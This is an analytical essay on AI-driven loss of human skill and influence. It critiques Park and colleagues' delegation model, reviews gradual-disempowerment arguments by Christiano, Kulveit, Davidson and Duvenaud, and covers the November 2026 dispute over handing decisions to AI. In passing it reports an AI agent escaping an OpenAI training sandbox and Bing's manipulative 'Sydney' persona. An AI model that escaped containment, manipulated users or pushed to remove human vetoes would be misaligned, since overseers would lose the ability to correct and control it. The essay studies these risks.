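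Suppose people learn and forget at the same rate (α = β), a person has half of full skill (H = 0.5), and ε = 0.01. Learning is then 0.51 × 0.5 × (1 − D), or 0.255(1 − D), and forgetting is 0.5D, both multiplied by the same rate. The two are equal when D = 0.255 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.34, so this person's skill falls if they delegate more than about 34% of tasks. For someone with 90% of full skill, the limit is about 9%, because an expert has less left to learn and more to forget.

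The second equation says how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here K is the AI's capability, γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between that capability and their own skill, D̄ is how much everyone else delegates, and δ is the pressure to do the same. Together, the equations describe how people delegate because the AI is better, lose skill as a result, and then have even more reason to delegate.

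In the equations without random variation, full skill with no delegation remains stable until K reaches 1. The threshold was lower when Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, where the decline was steepest, and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. They conclude that a small improvement in AI near the threshold could cause a sudden collapse in human skill.

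Park and colleagues also tested a rule that people must do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.90, requiring this for 20% of tasks raised average skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full skill. They write in their introduction that the rule preserves the majority of human capability, but their own figures contradict this. In the simulation, people kept more than half of their skill only when they had to do 40% of tasks themselves.

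### Weak points in the calibration

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate, β, using four sets of results, on students, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and pilots. They calculated each value of β from a single figure for lost skill, so the equation was bound to fit, as they acknowledge. The figures also have problems. The 17% for students is a difference between two groups, not a decline. The 21% for colonoscopy may partly reflect different patients. The 38% for pilots appears to be the share who flew the wrong heading (six out of 16), but the model applies it as if every pilot had lost 38% of their skill over 20 years. Park and colleagues also cite the students with the tutor as evidence that people who keep practising recover, but those students had never fallen behind.

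The threshold also depends on assumptions that none of these studies tested. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8, so it is not very surprising that trouble begins once the AI exceeds that level. With the simulation's learning and forgetting rates, someone who still did half of all tasks themselves would end up with only about 41% of full skill. That seems too pessimistic for skills like steering an aircraft, which pilots kept with hardly any practice.

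For a broader test, Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation accounted for about 95% of the variation. But they used the spread of the internet as their measure of delegation, and people can have the internet without letting a machine do their mathematics. The last tests took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the results don't measure the effects of that kind of AI. Each round also tested different children, so the scores can't show individuals losing skills they once had. Most of the variation in such scores is between countries, so a model that starts each country near its own first score, as this one apparently does, will fit well even if it explains none of the change over time. The researchers accept that the scores cannot establish a cause.

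Their measure of AI capability is weaker still. They divide an AI's exam score by a human expert's, cap the result at 1, and average it over four tests, which cover general knowledge, medicine, law and short programming problems. GPT-4 gets 0.86, just above the threshold, but a less favourable estimate of its result on the American bar exam lowers this to 0.83, just below it. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gets 0.96. Their model would then predict that people with such AI soon delegate nearly everything, yet DeepMind's engineers were still steering or contributing to most code changes in late 2026. Exams test only part of what a job requires, and people's decisions to delegate depend on more than test scores.

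Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from their equations, but they are less cautious about recovery. They write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to relearn what it had lost, and that somebody with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to get back to half of full skill. Their equation gives about 92 steps. The larger figure seems to assume that learning stays as slow as it is at the beginning, whereas in the model it speeds up as skill returns. Complete delegation takes slightly longer than 92 steps to reduce full skill to 5%. By their equation, people could therefore relearn a skill about as fast as they lost it, but they would have to work without AI the whole time, even though it still did the job better than they could.

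## The argument since 2019 that people will lose influence gradually

Since 2019, several researchers have argued that AI could weaken people's ability to correct their society, as well as an operator's ability to correct a machine. This includes a company's power to replace a careless supervisor and voters' power to replace a government that lets companies grow careless. In the researchers' scenarios, people end up with little influence over the economy, culture or the state, even though no machine rebels and most machines do roughly what their owners ask.

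### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an early and influential version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described two kinds of failure, one gradual and one sudden. Both differ from the stereotype, which he doubted, of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and seizes power.

The gradual kind starts from a difference between two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, speeds up the first task far more than the second. The rest of the argument goes like this:

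1. People already find it easier to pursue what they can measure, such as reported crime, than what they care about, such as crime.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search a vast number of strategies for the one that scores best.
3. People will try to harness it with proxies, such as profit for value to customers, or few complaints for good policing.
4. With enough searching, the best way to improve a proxy stops being the intended one. A police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them.
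5. At first people notice and repair the proxies. As society grows more complicated, they need AI to find the repairs, and that AI also pursues something measurable.
6. Eventually, people's own thinking about the future they want has little effect on where society goes.

The first four steps describe an old problem. Ellul complained about it in 1954, and people encounter it when they are turned down over a credit score. Step 5 matters most for human control because it concerns whether people can tell the proxy from the real thing. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people will vaguely sense it, but they will also be getting richer, and the machines will be good at making things look prosperous. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals, as in Dafoe's argument about competition.

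*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates this as a prediction that AI will push measurable goals well past the point where they match what people want. If that is right, signs should appear long before AI can do most jobs, and some have. Video sites that maximise viewing time show clips that many viewers regret watching. But the viewers know they regret it, so this supports the first four steps and not the fifth. Ease of measurement may also matter less than Christiano supposes. A country's economic output is easy to measure, but it yields only a few hundred figures, which is very little data to learn from.

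Christiano argued on AXRP (2021), an AI safety interview podcast, that people could not simply reverse course later. By then, he said, they would have built a collective system far more powerful than themselves, and almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, most of whom would be machines, would oppose the reversal.

### Six claims about society

Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors turned such worries into a general theory. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call a society's institutions "aligned" to the extent that they give people what they want. They make six claims:

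1. Economies, governments and other large systems now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely on AI instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
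5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may be unable to survive.

The argument rests on the second claim. People exercise explicit control through votes, boycotts and strikes. They also have implicit control, which is the influence that comes from being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, even if they never try to use it.

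| System | Explicit control | Implicit control | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Choosing what to buy, boycotts, strikes | Firms need workers, whose wages then pay for what firms sell | Machines do the work, and people have no wages to spend |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas need living people to spread them | Machines create ideas and pass them on |
| State | Elections, consultation, protest | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Machines supply the revenue, administration and force |

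David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author, made the point in an 80,000 Hours interview released in January 2026: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

Implicit control hardly counts as control under Chin and colleagues' definition, since nobody sets a goal or checks the result. It is more like a minimum protection for people whose explicit control fails. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more than voting but is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. This differs from the earlier example of acceptance, in which younger fishermen misjudge the sea because they never saw it full of sharks. People may undervalue their own usefulness because they have always had it.

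### Work and wages

Customers can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas do their jobs, and they can pay for it mainly because they have jobs too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and that about 60% of its output pays for labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator did the sums, but a person still had to decide which sums were worth doing, and AI may take over that decision too.

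They expect four pressures to speed the change. Firms that closely supervise their AI will lose business to firms that don't. Software can be copied in minutes, whereas training a person takes years. Employers pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for people but not for machines. And young people will stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which will leave employers with less choice about automating those jobs.

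Kulveit and colleagues describe the 60% as remarkably stable for over a century. That figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Employees' pay and benefits alone made up about 58% of US gross domestic income (all income earned in the economy) around 1970, but that share had fallen by several points before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

Labour's share of income has fallen by a few percentage points over half a century, which makes it less stable than Kulveit and colleagues say. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and older kinds of automation, among other things, so the decline is not evidence that AI has begun to destroy labour's share. The decline was also easy to miss because it hardly showed from one year to the next.

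Firms' use of AI is a more direct test. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, manufacturing and finance, mostly by interviewing managers, engineers and workers. They found that employees were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer-service staff, for instance, now watch a chatbot talk to the customer. This is the kind of delegation the third claim describes, though at an early stage where firms still want a person present.

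The companies also used AI in very different ways, even for similar problems, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have real discretion over what happens to jobs. This is some evidence against the view that competition forces every firm down the same path, but it does not refute it. Competition works by driving firms that choose badly out of business, and three years of experiments at large companies are too short to show that. An employer's discretion also gives workers no influence unless the employer wants them to have it.

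### Would owners keep control?

The most obvious reply is that people will own the machines, which Tom Davidson (2025) argues in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson studies how AI could help small groups seize power, and he wrote these notes after a couple of days with the paper. He argues that even if wages disappear, the income from AI's work will go to the people who own it, and they can have AI invest the money for them. If AIs did earn wages, competition between endless copies would push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, so the AIs could save nothing. Governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson accepts that very few people would hold most of the wealth, but it would still belong to humans.

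Kulveit replied in the discussion below Davidson's post that each of these protections relies on a state that enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson asked how that was any different from today. Another participant gave the best answer, which was that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. In an economy without wages, everyone under retirement age would be in the same position as the pensioner.

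Duvenaud replied to 80,000 Hours that before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the new manufacturers personally, but they mostly failed to share in the new fortunes. He added that at the time of the interview, in August 2025, ordinary investors had no direct way to buy into Anthropic or xAI, two of the largest AI companies. Neither example is enough to support his argument. The aristocrats lost ground to other people, and most went on living very comfortably. As one of Davidson's defenders pointed out, rules that keep ordinary people from investing also keep AIs from investing, so they benefit only rich people.

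Legal ownership can still give people less control than it appears to. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical board of directors that overrules its AI's strategy and sees the share price collapse because the AI's strategy was better. The directors keep all their legal powers but can't use them without seriously harming the company, and if they are rewarded for the share price, they will probably stop overruling the AI.

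### Culture and what people want

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Songs, recipes, customs and beliefs compete for people's attention, and the ones people copy survive. Some are harmful, but until now they have all depended on people to survive. This limited the harm, because a group whose customs ruined it would shrink or lose out to its neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. The example is fairly weak, because a crusade and the Inquisition contributed more to the sect's disappearance than celibacy did.

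Once AI can write, recommend and respond to ideas, an idea can spread without benefiting its human audience. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data for later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality had spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

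AI could also replace people as companions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people have friends with limitless patience and affection, and that AI can supply both, along with tutoring and therapy. Some people already have AI romantic partners, and a growing number describe a chatbot as a close friend. Kulveit and colleagues don't think a world full of AI companions would obviously be bad in itself, but they expect people in it to be far less able to steer how their culture changes. Advice may matter more than affection, because a company whose chatbot advises millions of people can influence what they want.

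Davidson doubts that culture would turn against people as long as they have the money. He argues that machines may supply the films and arguments, but people will choose among them. Those who choose badly will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who do well. Kulveit replies that economists tend to take consumers' preferences as given, even though culture largely forms them. He points to anonymous political accounts whose owners earn very little but still influence the opinions of billionaires.

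This is where the theory relies most on the acceptance argument. To copy people who are flourishing, others have to recognise flourishing, and they learn what it looks like from the same culture. If that culture has taught them to admire people who hand every decision to a machine, copying will make things worse. But some things harm people even when their culture accepts them. The Americans who stopped remarking on unusual heat still wrote gloomier posts when it was hot, and smokers died of lung cancer in a society that found smoking glamorous. Davidson's mechanism should therefore work tolerably well for illness, pain and poverty. Because losing influence does not hurt, the mechanism is much less reliable for that.

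Another participant in the discussion doubted that AI would win the argument simply by producing more material. The participant's example was Louis XVI's court, which read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because no one who defended them was as witty. AI could make wit plentiful, so even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the material, theirs might be just as entertaining as the rest, and people could pick the side they found more convincing. This is a fair point about public persuasion, but it applies less well to an AI adviser or companion that somebody talks to alone every evening.

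### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think ordinary people won rights partly because governments depended on them for money, soldiers and officials. In 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, after four years in which millions of them had fought or made munitions. The theory also predicts that a government with another source of income will listen less to its people, and political scientists have found something like this in "rentier states", which get their income from oil or other rents instead of taxes.

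AI could provide all three things at once. Taxes on a few AI companies could replace taxes on workers. A ruler with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd. Software that makes no exceptions could replace officials who now bend rules for unusual cases. Laws could also become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

The historical evidence is more mixed than this. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them for any war. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one afterwards. Retired people are probably the best counterexample, since they do little paid work and no fighting, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Explicit control can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country's whole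 population has ever been in the pensioners' position, so there is also no direct evidence for the most important part of the second claim.

Duvenaud does not expect voting to preserve people's influence. In Wiblin's highlights of the interview, he predicts that candidates will promise to keep people in charge and then find that they can't slow automation without losing to rival countries, which will frustrate voters every time. He notes that no one held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. He also expects unemployed citizens to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger state income will be the only way to get ahead. Wiblin saw a tension, since people with more free time and AI helpers ought to have more political power, not less. Duvenaud agreed that they would be formidable, and said governments would crack down on them for that reason.

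Davidson can easily believe that ordinary citizens could lose out in this way, but he struggles to see how the people at the top could. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. If AI is aligned, in the sense that it does what its users want, these people will have truthful advisers to warn them. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they have strong reasons to avoid losing control.

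Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large organisations, where the person nominally in charge is often more of a servant. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, its officials may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Kulveit and Duvenaud both mention the British monarch. The government still collects taxes in his name, but he has almost no say in how they are spent. A participant objected that the Crown did not lose its powers quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled when his opponents invited in another king. On that reading, the monarchy is a better model for a violent takeover by AI than for a gradual loss.

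Much of this dispute is about what to call the result. If a few hundred people keep control of the machines and everyone else loses all influence, Davidson calls it a concentration of power, which he considers a serious danger. The other eight billion people would be disempowered whatever it is called, and this is the second of the two possibilities Kaczynski described. Kulveit and his co-authors still have to show that the few hundred would lose control too, which is the weakest part of their case.

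### How one failure leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between institutions through the same connections that let them restrain each other. People usually hope that a well-functioning institution will restrain a failing one, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. But tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both lawmakers and the public. A remedy can also move a problem somewhere else. If people lose their wages and the state supports them, they no longer starve, but the state gains power over them that it did not have when it depended on their taxes. If the state protects them from manipulative AI, it gains a say in what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it easier for anyone who can manipulate voters to govern.

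Davidson asked why only failures should spread, since people start with wealth, votes and a culture that mostly suits them, and each of these could help preserve the others. A co-author answered that the effects could go either way, and that the most worrying case was the spread of a belief that people should hand over power to AI as fast as possible. Neither could say how strong these effects are. The fifth claim therefore shows how failures might spread, but gives no reason to expect them to spread faster than repairs.

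### Prosperity that hides the loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people have at least as much as before, but less and less of what happens depends on them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or freedom. A made-up example shows how the first can turn into the second. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and people receive all of it. AI then expands the economy to 10,000, and people's share falls to 5%. Their income is now 500, five times what it was, but other interests direct 95% of the economy. If competition from the machines then makes land, energy and food 20 times more expensive, 500 spent on them buys only what 25 used to.

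People in the first stage would have little reason to complain. Kulveit and colleagues say that growth could hide the shift in power. In their simplified model, wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers who judged their prospects by their pay would be most confident just before the collapse. Duvenaud also expects a long comfortable period, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy doubles repeatedly. He thinks the danger will come when some basic resource runs short and others begin to see an acre of garden for one family as a scandalous waste.

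In this version, the acceptance argument holds even if no one forgets anything. Its third premise was that conditions get worse in steps too small to notice. Here, the conditions people normally watch get better, but people become less able to change them if they ever need to, and hardly anyone checks for that while life is good. By the standard used earlier, someone in the first stage has lost little as a private person, since they can reach nearly all their own goals, but they have lost the goals that people can only reach together, such as deciding what the rest of the economy is for.

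Wiblin asked why machines with the whole solar system to use would squeeze people off the Earth, and why people would not have made a deal with them beforehand. Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of the deal. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. The monkeys might be safe if a single government decided to protect the forest, but if the city grows one house at a time, somebody always has a reason to take the next bit of land. The comparison is good, but it assumes that the machines or their owners are as divided as householders, and elsewhere Duvenaud expects the ability to coordinate to improve. He considers it an open question whether that will happen before people have lost their say.

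### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that nobody in these accounts fights back. Jedlička says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the social mechanisms that usually interrupt such trends. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and provoke opponents to organise too. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Countries also differ, so AI is unlikely to have the same effects in the European Union, China and the United States. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI change society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

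He makes the same complaint about a related theory, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. In her account, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, could gradually weaken a society until some shock brings it down. Kasirzadeh also compares this to a boiling frog, but her scenario ends in a sudden collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think no shock is necessary.

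The objection is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and Duvenaud's activists are not passive. But they do treat resistance briefly, and mostly as something that fails. Even if people resist, they may lose, as the Luddites and the handloom weavers did. American screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, because the studios needed scripts. People whose work nobody needs would have no such leverage. This is the strongest point in favour of the theory of implicit control, and Jedlička does not answer it. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. If people's power to resist shrinks in the meantime, the later the unrest comes, the less likely it is to succeed.

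The idea has begun to reach the general public. CBS News covered it in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. This wider attention is some evidence for Jedlička's view that people react to what they expect.

### Can the problem wait?

Davidson thinks preparing for a gradual loss of influence can mostly wait. A coup or a takeover by AI might be over before anyone could respond, so people have to prepare for it now. A gradual loss would give them time to observe and understand it better, with help from powerful AI. He guesses that all of humanity losing power gradually, with the alignment problem solved, is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. He also thinks that handing over decisions to well-aligned AI might be good.

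He also argues that the scenario is most distinctive if AI is somewhat misaligned, so that it serves people poorly without trying to seize power, and that this condition may not last. AI that is nearly good enough could do years of alignment research in a few weeks and become better, while AI that is bad enough to sabotage the research fits the more familiar takeover scenario. The co-author replied that even if alignment is solved, companies in a race may not use the solution if well-aligned systems cost more or perform worse.

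Waiting also depends on people noticing the loss and still being able to act on it. Davidson doubts that culture could change enough to stop them from noticing or acting, because radical change often happens as an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. Evidence on shifting baselines counts against this. Americans' idea of normal weather changed within about five years, and many people who had opposed same-sex marriage changed their minds. When Davidson tried to write the most convincing version of the scenario, he described people who adopt beliefs that justify what competition makes them do, and who prefer AI that doesn't tell them where this is leading. He found it more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

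Duvenaud is far more pessimistic. In Wiblin's highlights, he puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%, where doom means the destruction of almost everything he values. This estimate isn't comparable to Davidson's guess, because it also covers sudden takeovers, and the future he considers most likely is a period of gradual loss followed by a fast one. He says his estimate would be only 5% or 10% if he thought a world of thriving, competing machines was a good outcome in itself. He calls his analysis amateur and hopes that historians, economists and sociologists will be annoyed enough to do it properly.

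## Whether people should keep the final say

Duvenaud's forecast is bleak partly because he thinks people would lose something important even if machines ran the world well without them. Some people who work on AI disagree and think we should hand over certain decisions on purpose once machines make them better than we do. The disagreement became public in November 2026, when executives of rival AI companies argued about it in interviews and online.

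### The case for handing over decisions

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that well-aligned AI could be much better in every respect. He thinks that once such AI exists, letting people make the big decisions would be like letting a ten-year-old make them. He cares much more about whether decisions are good for people and match what they would have wanted than about who makes them.

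Davidson adds that handing over decisions could increase people's effective control of events. This fits the definition of control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. If people in a town want nobody to die on its roads and human drivers keep crashing, they gain control over that outcome by letting safer machines drive. Chin and colleagues likewise think that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But if a machine also chose the goals, people would control nothing, even if they liked the results.

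The moral case for handing control to machines is strongest where lives are at stake. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and machines would kill 200. Keeping people at the wheel would mean 800 more deaths a year, including pedestrians who had no say in the decision. Madison Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes supporters as extending this argument to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They think that once AI does these things better than anyone, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical.

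The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned in 2022 whether control is always good. In Chin and colleagues' summary, he argues that self-control is usually good but control over others is not, with slavery as the obvious example, so some kinds of control over AI might be wrong too. The comparison is strongest if AI systems have interests of their own, which nobody has established. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. Their views are similar, since Nyholm also distinguishes several kinds of control, direct or indirect and robust or fragile, and people could give up one kind and keep another.

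### Four arrangements

"Handing over decisions" can mean very different things, and an argument for one arrangement may be no argument for another.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What people need to take the decision back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person, after hearing from the machine | Nothing, because they never gave it up | A doctor looks at the spots an AI has marked and makes the diagnosis |
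| Revocable delegation | The machine | A choice to do so, at a cost they can bear | Software orders a shop's stock, but the staff still know how |
| Delegation revocable only on paper | The machine | Skills, information or alternatives they no longer have | Directors may overrule their company's AI, but doing so would ruin the company |
| Permanent transfer | The machine | Nothing would be enough | An AI commands the armed forces and nobody can switch it off |

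People already delegate decisions to each other in ways they can reverse. In 1997, the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, partly because politicians had a habit of cutting them before elections. Inflation stayed close to the government's target for the next ten years, so ministers got better at reaching their own goal by giving up a decision. Davidson hopes for the same effect from AI. But Parliament can take the power back by passing a law, and the Treasury can overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances.

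People can lose the practical ability to revoke a delegation while keeping the legal right to do so, for example when the staff who could do the work retire or the last competing supplier closes. They can also lose control when they only take advice, because an official who approves every recommendation without reading it makes the decision in a formal sense only.

Davidson's argument supports revocable delegation better than permanent transfer. An AI could make better decisions than people and still let them take those decisions back. Davidson could answer that people would use that power badly, as a ten-year-old with a veto would.

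### The value of a veto

How much a veto is worth depends on how sure people are that the AI is well aligned. Suppose they are 95% sure. Compared with deciding for themselves, they gain 10 if they are right and lose 100 if they are wrong. A working veto costs them 1, in delays and in good decisions they wrongly overrule, but it lets them stop four out of five badly aligned systems before any harm is done. On average, they gain:

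- permanent transfer: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5
- revocable delegation: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 7.5
- delegation revocable only on paper: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 3.5

The paper veto scores worst because people still face the delays but can't stop anything. If they were 99.5% sure the AI was aligned, permanent transfer would score higher than revocable delegation, 9.45 to 8.85. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the disagreement depends on people's confidence that the AI is aligned. Davidson is describing AI that we know to be aligned, and with enough confidence, the chance to correct mistakes is no longer a good enough reason to keep the final say.

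Nobody has good grounds for that much confidence yet. In September 2026, an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment OpenAI was using for training. OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Even a system that behaves well for years may meet situations that nobody tested, and people who relied on it for information would have trouble finding out whether it still behaved well.

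Some experts also expect that the problem won't be solved in time. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed experts for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, published in March 2026. One contributor, Stiennon (2026), formerly on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the methods for aligning AI don't fully work and probably won't be fixed by the time AI is powerful enough for this to matter. The center invited its experts rather than sampling them at random, and its essay question assumed transformative change. The answers are therefore useful for the reasons they give, but they can't show how common a view is among experts.

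### Self-government

Another reason to keep the final say would apply even if everyone were certain that an AI was aligned. In 1861, the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued against the old claim that a good despot would be the best form of government. He thought people whose ruler managed everything for them would become passive, because nobody thinks hard about matters they have no part in deciding. Many people go further and hold that running their own affairs is part of a good life, whatever it does for their character.

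Chin and colleagues cite Bales (2024), who distinguishes three things AI could do to people. It could dominate them by exercising power over them, incapacitate them so that they can't get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. A kind and competent AI ruler might disenfranchise everyone even while giving them comfortable lives.

The usual reply is that most people already have little individual control over the decisions that govern them. One voter among 150 million has almost no effect on who governs, and few people feel oppressed when experts set the safety rules for bridges. But voters acting together can remove a government, and their representatives can change the laws that give experts their authority.

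Anyone who values self-government in itself also has to say how many lives they would give up to keep it. But a town can save the 800 lives and keep the final say by voting to let machines drive, because it can vote again if it regrets the decision. The choice is hard only if a machine that people can't overrule would save many more lives than one they can, and supporters of handing over the final say have not given a convincing example.

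### The dispute of November 2026

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society, and urged his audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the consensus exists because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

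In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company told her he didn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed and thought it was better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay appeared, so the figure is best treated as a personal impression.

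On 25 November, Axios published Mills's report that a common view inside Anthropic favoured surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. They said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei:

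- In November 2024, he said that AI systems might come to lead scientific research and give orders to the people working on it.
- In an essay that year, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He noted that their judgment could derive from human values.
- In February 2026, he told the *New York Times* that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
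- The same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Mills included this remark and an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Executives at rival companies had meanwhile publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

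Amodei replied on X the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no society should trade away its legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify giving up self-rule. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) adds that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

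Amodei's main point was that Axios had confused an AI completing a task with an AI governing society. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the second "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used that month about a gradual handover. He described his view as mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He said more automation would save lives, but companies might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how freely AI builds the next AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

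Most of the remarks Axios collected fit this distinction, since they concern particular tasks. The one about distributing resources fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei offered it as only one possibility, though. Critics disagreed about how much to believe him. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's public record, and pointed out that "some decision-making power" is so broad that it covers anyone using a coding agent. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that nobody had voted for companies to build machines meant to replace people.

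### Where tasks become government

Driving a single car is clearly a task rather than a form of government. But if one company's software drove every car in a city, its rules about who gives way and which streets to use would serve many of the purposes of traffic law. Screening one tenant is also a task, yet the scores that shut out Mary Louis helped determine who could live where. Delegating enough tasks to AI can produce something like government without anybody choosing it, even if people oppose AI government in principle.

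Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the whole industry. He thinks company leaders know a handover is unpopular and have no better plan, apart from improving their monitoring and hoping for the best. He considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligent AI at all.

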